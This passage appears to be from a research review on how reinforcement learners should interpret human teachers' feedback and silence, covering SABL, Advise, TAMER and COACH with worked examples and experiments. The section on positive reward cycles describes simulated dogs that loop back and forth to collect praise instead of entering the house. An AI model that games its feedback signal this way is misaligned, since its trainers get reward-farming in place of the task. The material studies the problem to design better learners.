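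### Evidence from other studies

All of these results come from one set of experiments by one group. The 2014 conference paper by Loftin et al., their technical report of the same title and the journal article describe the same two volunteer studies and simulations, with identical success rates and an identical table for the grid. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin and colleagues, reuses the volunteer sessions to count teaching strategies. No other group appears to have published a replication of either volunteer study.

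The same researchers did try a version of SABL on a longer task with new teachers. Peng and colleagues report that the dog in the house with coloured rooms learned to carry out the command in 90% of tasks, and that two thirds of the workers succeeded with all six of theirs. This shows that people without special training can teach such a learner a task with several steps, but the researchers didn't compare the learner with one that ignored silence.

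The dog also started with a guess about what each command meant, and most of the training runs were inactive. Interpreting the teachers' silence may have contributed to the dog's success, but it would have had some success without any feedback.

The dog did worst when it took small, quick steps, succeeding in 77.8% of tasks, compared with over 90% for each of the other three combinations of step size and speed. Peng and colleagues suggest too much feedback in quick succession was the cause. Two punishments for the same wrong step could reach the dog while it was still planning its next move. It would switch to a new plan after the first punishment, count the second against that plan, and go back to what it had been doing.

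## What happens when teachers are told how their silence will be read?

A designer can tell all teachers beforehand how the learner will interpret their silence, instead of inferring each teacher's habits. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), with 26 volunteers who judged recorded games of Pac-Man. The learner used Advise, an algorithm that ignores silence unless someone assigns it a meaning.

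### How Advise combines comments with experience

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) designed Advise for a learner that has a reward function as well as a teacher. In Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, the reward function is the score. The learner gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The teacher labels some of the learner's moves right or wrong.

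For each action in each situation, Advise counts the positive comments and subtracts the negative ones. The result is Δ, and the probability that the action is good is

P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where C is the probability that a comment is correct, so 1 − C plays the part of ε. The formula is Bayes' rule with starting odds of 1 to 1. With C = 0.7, each positive comment multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each negative comment divides them by the same number. One positive comment gives a probability of 0.7. Two give 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

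The learner also has its own action probabilities, based on its scores so far. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. In this example, the learner's own probabilities slightly favor "up", but the teacher has criticized that move once and praised "left" twice.

| Move | Learner's own probability | Δ | P(good) | Product | Final probability |
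|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.40 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Left | 0.30 | +2 | 0.84 | 0.253 | 0.48 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.19 |
| Down | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.10 |

Silence leaves Δ unchanged. This suited Griffith and colleagues' simulated teachers, who commented with the same probability after every action, right or wrong, so their silence had a likelihood ratio of 1. In a second version of the algorithm, for tasks with only one correct action per situation, praise for one action counts against the others. This version ranks actions exactly as SABL does when SABL's two silence rates are equal.

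The designer has to supply C, and in tests by Griffith and colleagues, a low estimate did more harm than a high one. When comments were correct 80% of the time but the learner assumed 55%, it learned barely faster than without a teacher. Assuming 100% sped up learning in the two games they tried, though they warn that trusting comments too much can lead to a worse policy, especially if comments are rare.

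*Policy Shaping* was published at NIPS, where a reviewer asked about a kind of silence that Advise can't represent. Someone training a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, later only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. When she stops rewarding a step, her silence means that the step is no longer enough, but Advise still counts the earlier praise. Griffith and colleagues replied that the praise only steers exploration, and that the learner's own experience of the environment's rewards should produce the proper behaviour once the praise subsides. That may work in Pac-Man, where the learner can also learn from the score, but the cartoon dog has no score.

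### The same games, judged twice

Cederborg and colleagues made five-minute videos of their own Pac-Man games. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, giving the teacher time to press "c" for a correct action, "b" for a bad one, or nothing. All the teachers judged the same videos, so no teacher's feedback could be more useful just because she had seen more instructive moves.

Each volunteer played the game for five minutes, judged a practice video, and then judged one video on each of two boards, numbered 2 and 3. The instructions at this stage explained the buttons and did not mention silence. On average, people pressed nothing about 30% of the time.

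The researchers then revealed that they were studying how Pac-Man should handle missing feedback, and gave 13 people each of these rules:

- **Silence is good.** Pac-Man will assume that silence means it made no mistake. Press "b" whenever it could have done better, stay silent when it does reasonably well, and press "c" only when you are sure that it took the best action.
- **Silence is bad.** Pac-Man will assume that silence means it could have done better. Press "c" when it does reasonably well, stay silent when it isn't doing very well, and press "b" only when you are sure that it made a serious mistake.

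Teachers should focus on punishment under the silence-is-good rule and on reward under the silence-is-bad rule. People judged the same two videos again under the new rules, but flipped left to right, which made the games look new while keeping the decisions the same. The researchers had assigned people so that the two groups would be similar in skill at the game, amount of feedback and share of positive feedback.

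The researchers then gave each set of comments to new learners that used Advise with C = 0.7 and played 1,000 games. The learners always mastered both boards eventually, so the researchers compared their average scores over all the games, which are higher when a learner masters the boards sooner.

| Source of comments | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
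| People with open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence is good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence is bad | 459 | 410 |

Neither rule improved on the open instructions, but everyone had received the open instructions first. By the time people heard the new rule, they had already judged three videos and may have been tired or bored. A third group that judged the mirrored videos under the open instructions would have shown how much the order mattered. The order can't explain the gap between the two new rules, though, because both groups heard theirs at the same point.

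That gap is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. Cederborg and colleagues ran the learner 30 times on each teacher's comments and treated the resulting 390 runs per group as separate observations. Repeated runs give a precise measure of the learner's luck but little information about how much 13 other teachers might have differed. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that luck varies as much with a teacher as without one, and attributing the rest of the spread to the teachers. The advantage of the silence-is-bad rule is then 12 ± 11 points on board 2 and 39 ± 33 on board 3, so it is probably real but could be very small.

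### Why people did better than the simulated teacher

People with open instructions beat the simulated teacher by 18 points on board 2 and 41 on board 3, although the researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best because it knew a policy that always won. This result is much more secure, since the same correction gives margins of about 5 and 19 points.

The simulated teacher approved a move only if its own winning policy would have made it. It labeled a move bad when a recorded player took a different route that would also have won. Its feedback was sensible where only one move would do, such as when Pac-Man had to escape a ghost, but elsewhere it discouraged good play. People could recognize several ways to win and approve of all of them.

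Cederborg and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, including Cederborg, followed it up in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), using simulated teachers in two small grid tasks. One grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which ran alongside pits. Training took longer when the teacher approved of both routes than when the teacher approved of only one, even if that was the risky route. The learner's average reward stayed measurably below the best possible until game 109 when the teacher approved of only the risky route, and until game 177 when the teacher approved of both.

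In a grid with wide corridors and many equally good routes, the slowest teacher praised a single path and was silent everywhere else. Approving of every good action therefore isn't always the better strategy, and it may not be why people won at Pac-Man. Sahni and colleagues mention that people may have steered the learner towards a policy that was easier to learn. The simulated teacher also said nothing about moves it hadn't encountered in its own training, so it and the human teachers may have differed in how much they commented as well as in what they approved of.

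### When only the teacher follows the rule

Only the teachers followed the agreement about silence. The learner still ignored silence, so the scores in the table do not show how well such an agreement works. When a teacher in the silence-is-good group said nothing about an acceptable move, she meant to approve of it, but Advise discarded her approval. This probably happened often, because the recorded players were fairly competent. On board 3, comments given under the open instructions raised the score by 59 points over having no teacher, compared with 56 under the silence-is-bad rule and only 17 under the silence-is-good rule.

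The rules also changed which moves people were supposed to praise or criticize, not just what silence meant. The silence-is-bad group was told to praise any reasonable move and criticize only serious mistakes, while the silence-is-good group was told to praise only the best moves and criticize anything short of that. If the simulated teacher did badly because it was too strict, the silence-is-good rule may have made people strict in a similar way, so their comments could have been worse as well as fewer.

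That rule is also hard to follow. Suppose Pac-Man takes a safe route that is slightly longer than necessary. Under the rule, the teacher should stay silent because Pac-Man is doing reasonably well, but she should also press "b" because it could have done better. Some people may have stayed silent and others pressed "b". A cleaner test would keep the same standard for a good move and change only which button people don't press.

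### Does silence mean approval by default?

Cederborg and colleagues also used the comments from the open instructions to train learners that ignored silence, counted it as good or counted it as bad. Counting it as good worked best on both boards. This gives silence the same weight as a press of "c", which by the reasoning behind SABL is right only for a teacher who never lets an apparent mistake pass.

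The researchers then tested every combination of the two rules for teachers and the learner's two readings of silence. Counting silence as good still worked better than counting it as bad, even for teachers who had been told silence would count as bad. One explanation they consider is that people naturally use silence to approve, and do it so persistently that instructions only cause confusion.

They also raise a simpler explanation. Without using anyone's judgments, they trained one learner with a positive comment on every recorded move and another with a negative comment on every one. The all-positive learner did significantly better. A random player almost always dies, whereas the recorded players sometimes won, so a move was worth trying simply because it was in the recordings. Counting silence as good makes the learner imitate the recorded players wherever the teacher said nothing.

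A small calculation shows how this could produce the mismatch between rule and reading. Suppose 80% of the recorded moves are good, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the teacher follows the silence-is-bad rule loosely and is half as likely to be silent after a good move as after a bad one. Her silence then lowers the odds that a move is good only to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. With C = 0.7, Advise gives the move a probability of 0.5 if it ignores silence, 0.3 if it treats silence as bad and 0.7 if it treats silence as good. Treating silence as good comes closest, even though the teacher meant the opposite, because Advise starts from even odds instead of 4 to 1.

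The experiment therefore can't show whether silence more often means approval or disapproval when teachers haven't been told how it will be read. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare how often people were silent after good moves and after bad ones, as Loftin and colleagues did for the dog game. Hardly anyone in that game gave feedback only for mistakes, so silence was more often a sign of disapproval. Pac-Man is a single game with competent players, while the dog starts out untrained, so people might well use silence differently in the two.

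Psychologists have studied the same ambiguity with people as the learners. In *The Role of Blank in Verbal Reinforcement Combinations*, Tamase and Hatayama tested an earlier hypothesis that people who hear either "right" or nothing will take silence to mean "right". About half did, and the other half took it to mean "wrong". The results suggest that their interpretation depended on whether they thought "right" was a response to their correct answers. Those who did took silence to mean "wrong", as I-SABL does with a teacher who rewards only correct actions.

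In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback*, Siegel and Downey found that college students learned a concept better when they heard only "wrong" or nothing than when they heard only "right" or nothing. The difference remained when the researchers controlled how often the students got feedback. One possible reason is that people find it easier to treat silence as approval than as criticism. If so, teachers might also find it more natural to follow a rule that silence means approval, provided the rule is clearly worded and the learner follows it too.

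### Can people learn to follow a rule?

Recent work on a different kind of feedback suggests that people can adapt to what a learner assumes, within limits. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the better of two paths taken by a delivery vehicle. Some learners assume that people choose the path with more total reward, while others assume that people choose the path whose mistakes lose less reward compared with the best possible decisions. The researchers used worked examples and practice to teach ten people to compare paths by total reward and ten others to compare them by mistakes. Each group followed its rule more closely than an untrained group did.

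When people learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the total-reward rule carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the rule about mistakes was so demanding that people got tired. Getting people to follow a rule more closely also did not guarantee better learning, since the learner did comparatively poorly with answers from people trained on total reward. The results show that people can learn a rule for choosing. But because the researchers excluded every answer of "can't tell", the nearest thing to silence in their task, it remains unclear whether people can also learn a rule for when to withhold an answer.

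Some robot systems assume a rule about silence without checking that people follow it. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe two, IWR and Sirius, in which a person can take over the robot's controls. When she doesn't, both systems train on the robot's own actions as examples to copy, though they weight them differently. This treats silence as approval, so it relies heavily on the supervisor's judgment. In the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections were better than what the robot was doing in only 52% to 70% of cases, so even a takeover was weak evidence that the robot's action was wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) presents a more cautious algorithm for supervisors who have only an emergency stop. It learns to avoid being stopped, but doesn't assume that this alone determines the right policy.

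A designer can both announce a rule and have the learner infer the teacher's strategy. She could tell teachers that silence means approval and set the learner's initial probability that they will comply high, but below 100%. With the three candidate strategies from the I-SABL example, the punishment-focused one could start at 80% and the other two at 10% each. If the teacher then stays silent after two actions that the learner has already identified as wrong, the probability of the punishment-focused strategy drops to about 17% and that of the reward-focused one rises to about 82%. The learner would treat a compliant teacher's silence as approval from the first step, and two clear exceptions would be enough to cast doubt on whether a teacher was following the rule.

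## Is feedback a reward to collect, a verdict on the action or a comment on progress?

SABL, I-SABL and Advise all assume that a teacher judges each action separately and always by the same standard. Suppose the cartoon dog correctly runs left toward a rat on the left twenty times in a row. Its teacher watches every run, but rewards most of the first ten and none of the last ten. Whether the dog should change its behavior depends on what the rewards meant.

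A dog trainer may mean her feedback as a reward to collect, as a verdict on whether each run was correct, or as a comment on progress, given when the dog does better than usual. Silence means something different in each case.

| If feedback is | then silence is | and when praise for a mastered action stops, the learner should |
|---|---|---|
| a reward to collect | a payment of zero | look for something that pays more |
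| a verdict on the action | evidence for or against it, depending on the teacher's strategy | doubt the action, if the teacher is reward-focused |
| a comment on progress | a sign that the learner did about as well as usual | carry on |

### Learners that collect rewards

Standard reinforcement learning treats feedback as a reward to collect. The learner adds up the rewards it expects to follow each action, usually giving later ones less weight, and picks the action with the highest total. Silence adds nothing to the total, so such a learner should drop a behaviour once the praise for it ends. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people often don't respond to praise this way. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way after he graduates, when the mentor no longer reads his work.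 He took the praise as information about good writing, and the end of the praise doesn't make that information false.

A learner that treats feedback as reward to collect can also go wrong while the praise continues. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a three-by-three grid of tiles in which a dog starts at the bottom left and should walk to a house at the top right. The dog should go up the left side and along the top, avoiding the other four tiles, which are garden.

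Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every correct step, including a step out of the garden, and −1 for every wrong one. The dog can earn 4 points by walking up, up, right and right into the house, which ends the day's training. But it can earn more by turning back on the last tile before the house and stepping down into the garden (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1) and right (+1). This returns it to the same tile with 2 more points, and it can repeat the loop.

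This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of steps that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain:

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … + γⁿfₙ > 0

Here f₀ to fₙ are the teacher's responses along the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the learner values a reward that comes one step later. At γ = 0.9, the dog values endless laps at about 4.2 points and going into the house at 1 point. If γ were below about 0.74, the dog would go into the house, because the punishment comes first and the later rewards would count for too little to make up for it.

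The teacher can remove the loop by making the punishment for entering the garden at least three times as large as each reward, or by staying silent along the path and rewarding the dog only for reaching the house. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a general method for adding rewards to a task's own without misleading a reward collector. Applied to feedback, the method gives every situation a fixed score, called its potential, and the feedback for a step is γ times the new situation's score minus the old one's. If γ is 1, the gains and losses around any loop cancel. The guarantee that the feedback won't mislead the learner assumes fixed scores, but Bahrpeyma notes that in practice feedback shifts during training.

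### TAMER looks one step ahead

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids loops by changing how the learner uses the feedback. The program builds a model that predicts how the teacher will respond to each action in each situation. It then takes the action with the highest predicted response, without considering what may follow. In front of the house, it goes in because the predicted response is +1 for going in and −1 for stepping into the garden.

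A learner that looks only one step ahead would do poorly with most reward functions, but a person already takes the future into account when giving praise. The teacher rewards a step up the path because she knows it leads to the house, so the learner doesn't need to work this out for itself.

People take time to react, and a fast robot may have made several more moves by the time the teacher presses a button. TAMER therefore divides each piece of feedback among recent actions. In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot trials, reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, TAMER spread each press evenly over the actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so each press was spread over about eighteen actions.

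Ho and colleagues note that the short view stops the learner from applying feedback to later actions. It also doesn't help when the teacher praises every step that stays on the path, whether forwards or backwards, because TAMER then predicts the same praise for both directions, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Do people teach as if the learner collects rewards?

Ho and colleagues used the garden to test two hypotheses about what people expect their feedback to do. If people use feedback as reinforcement, a reward that the learner will try to maximize, they should avoid positive reward cycles or remove them when they appear. If they use it as communication, they have no reason to worry about cycles, because a learner that takes praise to mean "correct" will not repeat a cycle to get more praise. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015)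 reported two of the experiments, and the 2019 article reanalyses them and adds five more.

In the first experiment, 39 Mechanical Turk workers responded to one step by each of 24 dogs. They used a slider that ran from −1 (a mild electric shock) through −0.5 (a scolding), 0 (doing nothing) and +0.5 (praise) to +1 (treats). Because each dog took only one step, nobody could respond to a dog's history. These teachers were rarely silent, with only about a tenth of their responses near zero.

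The average teacher's responses added up to +1.20 over the large loop around the grid, which runs up the path and back down through the garden. The researchers also asked each participant which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had responded in a way that made at least one loop worth repeating for a dog.

A replication with 80 more people tested whether the labels on the slider mattered. Forty could use only physical consequences (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and forty only words. Loops appeared in the responses of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

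In the most direct test, three experiments with 180 people each, the learner responded to feedback, so participants could see the loops happen. The learner was a dog in two of the experiments and a four-year-old boy in the third. Some participants taught one of four programs that collected rewards, and others taught one of two that treated feedback as evidence about the target policy. All the programs learned to stay on the path, but with the reward-collecting programs the learner kept walking around to get more praise. People could reliably teach only the evidence-based programs to complete the task.

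The participants did not reduce their praise when this happened. In the first of these experiments, they even gave more praise to the programs that were best at exploiting it. Yet the reward collectors could be taught. A simulated teacher taught all six programs within the same ten days of training by staying silent about correct steps on the path, punishing wrong ones and giving a large reward at the house. To do the same, people would have had to leave most correct steps unrewarded, and few seem to have found this natural.

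Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using feedback as communication. The evidence against reinforcement is strong, because the loops persisted when the labels or the learner changed, and even after direct experience of failure. The evidence for communication is more indirect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create loops by mistake, so a teacher could intend her praise as a reward and not notice the loop. The last three experiments make this less likely, but participants had at most 100 steps to work out why the dog wouldn't go home.

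People also meant different things by their feedback. The researchers grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their pattern of responses. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen judged where the dog ended up, so they praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house. The other eight fitted neither pattern. A learner that took praise to mean "this is the best action" would misread the group of sixteen.

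### Praise that fades

Communication doesn't explain everything people did. In another experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of what its teacher did, and it made no mistakes on days six and seven. Teachers praised correct steps less as the days went by. On the eighth day the dog walked the large loop, and the responses added up to +0.67, about half the figure for unfamiliar dogs. As the 2015 paper reports, 24 of the 37 teachers still gave the loop a positive total.

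Most of the loop's total reward disappeared when the dog behaved well for longer beforehand. In a version with 41 people, the dog was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop, and the total was then +0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). But people still praised correct steps at about 0.43, only a little below the mark for "Good dog!".

If praise means only "that was correct", teachers shouldn't give less of it over time, since the hundredth correct step is as correct as the first. Ho and colleagues say their model of feedback as communication doesn't fully explain the decline, and suggest that teachers may also be considering what the learner already knows. Boredom would also explain the decline. To separate these two explanations, researchers need a case in which the learner's history changes while the teacher's boredom stays the same.

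MacGlashan and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile by the shortest route that avoided the green tiles. The dog made three trips. On the first two, it behaved badly (straight across the green tiles), passably (a detour that avoided them) or well (the shortest permitted route), depending on the participant's group. On the last, it took the passable detour for every group. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of the last trip, which was identical for everyone.

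| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean response to the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised a step that the others criticized. All three groups had seen two trips, so fatigue can't explain the difference. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, meaning that it varies with how the learner has been behaving as well as with what it just did.

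The positive response after bad behaviour is the least certain of the three. It was significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test but would not have been on a two-sided test. The evidence that this group differs from each of the other two is stronger, with p-values below 0.01.

People can also interpret feedback according to what they think the teacher knows about them. Ho and colleagues cite psychological research in which learners took praise as a good sign if they thought the teacher didn't know their ability. If they thought the teacher did know it, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, because a teacher who thinks highly of a student doesn't praise her for an easy sum.

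### The advantage of an action

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward, which is the average of Q over all the actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one in s. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive for an action that is better than the learner's usual behavior and negative for one that is worse.

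Suppose that three actions are worth 10, 6 and 0. A teacher whose feedback equals the advantage would respond as follows.

| What the learner usually does | V | Response to the best action | Response to the middle action | Response to the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 0 | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| All three equally often | 5.3 | +4.7 | +0.7 | −5.3 |
| The middle action | 6 | +4 | 0 | −6 |
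| The best action | 10 | 0 | −4 | −10 |

This teacher gives the middle action +6 when the learner usually takes the worst one, 0 when the learner usually takes the middle one, and −4 when the learner usually does better. Animal trainers use this pattern deliberately when they reward a rough attempt and later stop accepting it. The teacher's feedback on the best action falls from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, so her praise fades even though she hasn't lost interest.

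In this model, silence means "as usual", so a learner that always takes the worst action hears nothing, just like one that always takes the best. This is a serious problem for reading silence as a verdict. Early in training, when most habits are bad, silence tends to follow mistakes, but by the end it follows correct actions. The teacher's rates of silence after mistakes and after correct actions therefore swap, although she applies the same rule throughout.

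Real teachers seem to follow this rule only in part. People who had twice seen the dog take the detour should have given feedback near zero when it did so again, because the dog was behaving as usual. Instead, their mean was −18.3, the harshest of the three groups. People who had seen better behaviour should have been harsher still, but they were slightly milder, and the difference wasn't significant. The results show that improvement can turn criticism into praise, but not that people stop giving feedback when a learner repeats a bad habit.

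A simpler account fits the three means at least as well. People may judge the step to be poor compared with the shortest route, but rate it less harshly because the dog has just stopped trampling the green tiles. Feedback would then still be a verdict on the action, adjusted for the learner's progress.

### How COACH learns from comments on progress

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for teachers who give this kind of feedback. In an ordinary actor-critic program, one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, the human teacher takes the critic's place.

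The actor is a policy with adjustable numbers θ, which set how likely the learner is to take each action. After an action a in situation s, the teacher gives feedback f, and the program changes the numbers by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes this action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ that raises that probability fastest. The learning rate α keeps each change small. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the update from favoring common actions just because they get feedback more often.

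In the simplest version, θ holds one preference for each action, and a higher preference makes the action more likely. Suppose the learner has three actions with equal preferences, takes one of them and receives +6, with α = 0.05. The preference for that action rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1 each, so the probability of the chosen action rises from 33% to about 40%. Feedback of −6 would instead lower it to about 27%.

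When the teacher is silent, f is 0, so the policy doesn't change. This fits the advantage model, in which silence means that the learner did as well as usual and has no reason to change. COACH therefore keeps a mastered behaviour after the praise stops.

If the feedback equals the advantage, the average change points in the direction that most increases the learner's total reward. COACH should therefore converge on a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better. The teacher can't see the learner's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching, which people can probably do fairly well. In the eight-day experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its programmed ability. Their ratings of its improvement since the previous day were much less accurate, with an average correlation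 of 0.44.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally with each of the three kinds of feedback they analysed, including feedback equal to the advantage. They propose a variant, E-COACH, and prove that it converges for all three.

### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

The published version of the COACH paper includes a simulation that compares the three ideas about feedback. The learner starts in one corner of an 8-by-5 grid and has to reach another corner without stepping on the six tiles directly between them. The researchers combined three learners with three simulated teachers and ran each pair 99 times. The learners were TAMER, COACH and Q-learning, a standard method that collects rewards.

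| Simulated teacher | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the task's own rewards: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden tile | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Did poorly, but learned when feedback could also affect earlier steps |
| Also gives +1 for each correct step | Did poorly because of reward cycles | Did best, by a small margin | Did well |
| Gives the advantage of each step | Mostly did poorly; 14% of runs still failed after 100 attempts | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

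As expected, each learner did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. The more useful result is that learners can perform badly when the feedback doesn't match. COACH performed best overall, since its one poor result came from a setting that prevented feedback from affecting earlier steps.

The teacher that praises each correct step is reward-focused, because it is silent after every mistake except a step onto a forbidden tile. TAMER and COACH learned from this teacher without interpreting its silence. But the study didn't include SABL or I-SABL, so it doesn't show how much faster a learner could have learned by treating those silences as disapproval. The third teacher also knew the learner's policy exactly, which no person does.

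### Robot trials and faint praise

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The teacher used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined separately trained skills. One of those two behaviours was driving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.

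In these trials, TAMER tended to forget what it had learned. In a test built to show why, the teacher used a rapid burst of rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball. The teacher then trained it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the teacher rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

TAMER had learned to predict a large response to staying still. The single reward was smaller than predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below the one for driving forward. For a program that predicts feedback, weaker praise than usual works like criticism. Silence would have been safer if the program skipped silent steps, as M−0 does. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any positive feedback strengthens the action that earned it.

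The TAMER in the grid simulation could not have shown this kind of forgetting. According to the published formula, it added up the feedback for each action, so a small reward could only raise the total. The simulation and the robot trials therefore tested rather different programs, although both were called TAMER.

The only teacher in the robot trials was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise for mastered behaviours and gave more for larger improvements. COACH is designed for this style of teaching. The trials show that it can learn quickly from an expert who knows how it works, but provide little evidence of how well it would learn from the public. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the algorithm to neural networks that learn from high-dimensional data in a 3D game, which required several additions to limit the human feedback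 needed.

In the robot version, an action that meets with silence isn't changed at the time, but it can be strengthened or weakened when the teacher next responds. The program keeps a fading record of its recent actions, called an eligibility trace, and applies each new response to all of them. An action's share of the response halves about every half second for responses of +1 and −1, but takes nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so a single +4 could strengthen almost everything the robot had done since training began. The teacher gave this reward at the end of a journey to the cylinder to reinforce the whole journey.

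### When a strategy-aware learner loses its praise

COACH does not update on silence, so it can handle fading praise. SABL's confidence in a mastered action falls gradually when the teacher rewards it less often, and much faster when she stops rewarding it altogether.

For the reward-focused teacher from the earlier examples (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9, ε = 0.05), silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.16. The dog is 99% sure that running left is correct, and the teacher, satisfied, stops pressing the button. The odds start at 99 to 1, and each silence multiplies them by that ratio. The probability that left is correct falls to 0.94 after one silence, 0.72 after two and 0.30 after three.

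The dog still runs left at this point, because "left" is at 0.30 and none of the other three edges has more than about 0.23. The fourth silence reduces "left" to 0.07, and the dog tries another edge. If the teacher stays silent, it tries each of the three wrong edges once and then returns to the left. To her, a well-trained dog seems to have suddenly forgotten what it knew. Rewarding its return restores its confidence for a while, but it will leave again unless she keeps rewarding it.

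A teacher can prevent this without rewarding every correct run. With the same teacher, SABL gains more from rewards than it loses from silences, on average, as long as μ+ stays below about 0.6, meaning she rewards at least about two in five of the runs she judges correct.

The garden experiments suggest that many people would stay on the safe side of this limit. After seven perfect days, participants' praise was still about half as strong as at the start. But they had a slider and had to respond to every step. Someone with a single reward button can't give half a reward, so she may press it half as often instead, which would put her close to the limit. The Mechanical Turk workers in Peng and colleagues' house task often stopped responding once the dog had learned a command.

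### Letting the strategy drift

A designer can protect the learner by having it allow for a change in the teacher's habits. Suppose SABL starts by assuming a 10% chance that the teacher has mostly stopped responding and is now silent after 90% of all actions, right or wrong. A run of silences could then mean either that the dog has been wrong all along, which is unlikely after so much praise, or that the teacher has mostly stopped responding.

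| Silences in a row | Probability of "left" with a fixed strategy | Probability of "left" with a 10% chance that the teacher has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

Even a 2% chance would keep the probability at 0.73 after three silences. The dog loses little when it learns something new, because one silence after a first attempt still lowers the probability of the chosen edge from 0.25 to 0.08, instead of to 0.05.

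The same allowance can also make mistakes persist. If the teacher once rewards a wrong run by accident, the probability of that edge rises from 0.25 to 0.86. With a fixed strategy, two silences are then enough to make the dog try another edge. With the 10% allowance, no number of silences is enough, because the program increasingly attributes them to a teacher who has stopped. The probability never falls much below 0.43, well above the 0.19 for each of the other edges. Only a punishment or a reward elsewhere would make the dog switch.

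Feedback in other situations can help the dog interpret silence. If the teacher still rewards correct runs at rats from above, she hasn't stopped giving rewards altogether, so the dog can treat her silence about rats from the left as more informative. But a teacher who follows the advantage model would give the same feedback to a dog that had mastered rats from the left and was still learning about rats from above. A single μ+ for all situations can't represent this teacher, however much it changes over time.

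It would therefore make more sense for μ+ to rise with the praise an action has already earned. For a run that has never been praised, μ+ could stay at 0.1, so silence would count heavily against it. For a run that the teacher has rewarded ten times, μ+ could be close to μ−, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and silence would mean almost nothing. An accidental reward would then protect a wrong run only slightly. The program can count past rewards exactly, so the designer only has to choose how fast μ+ rises or have the program estimate that rate from the teacher's behaviour.

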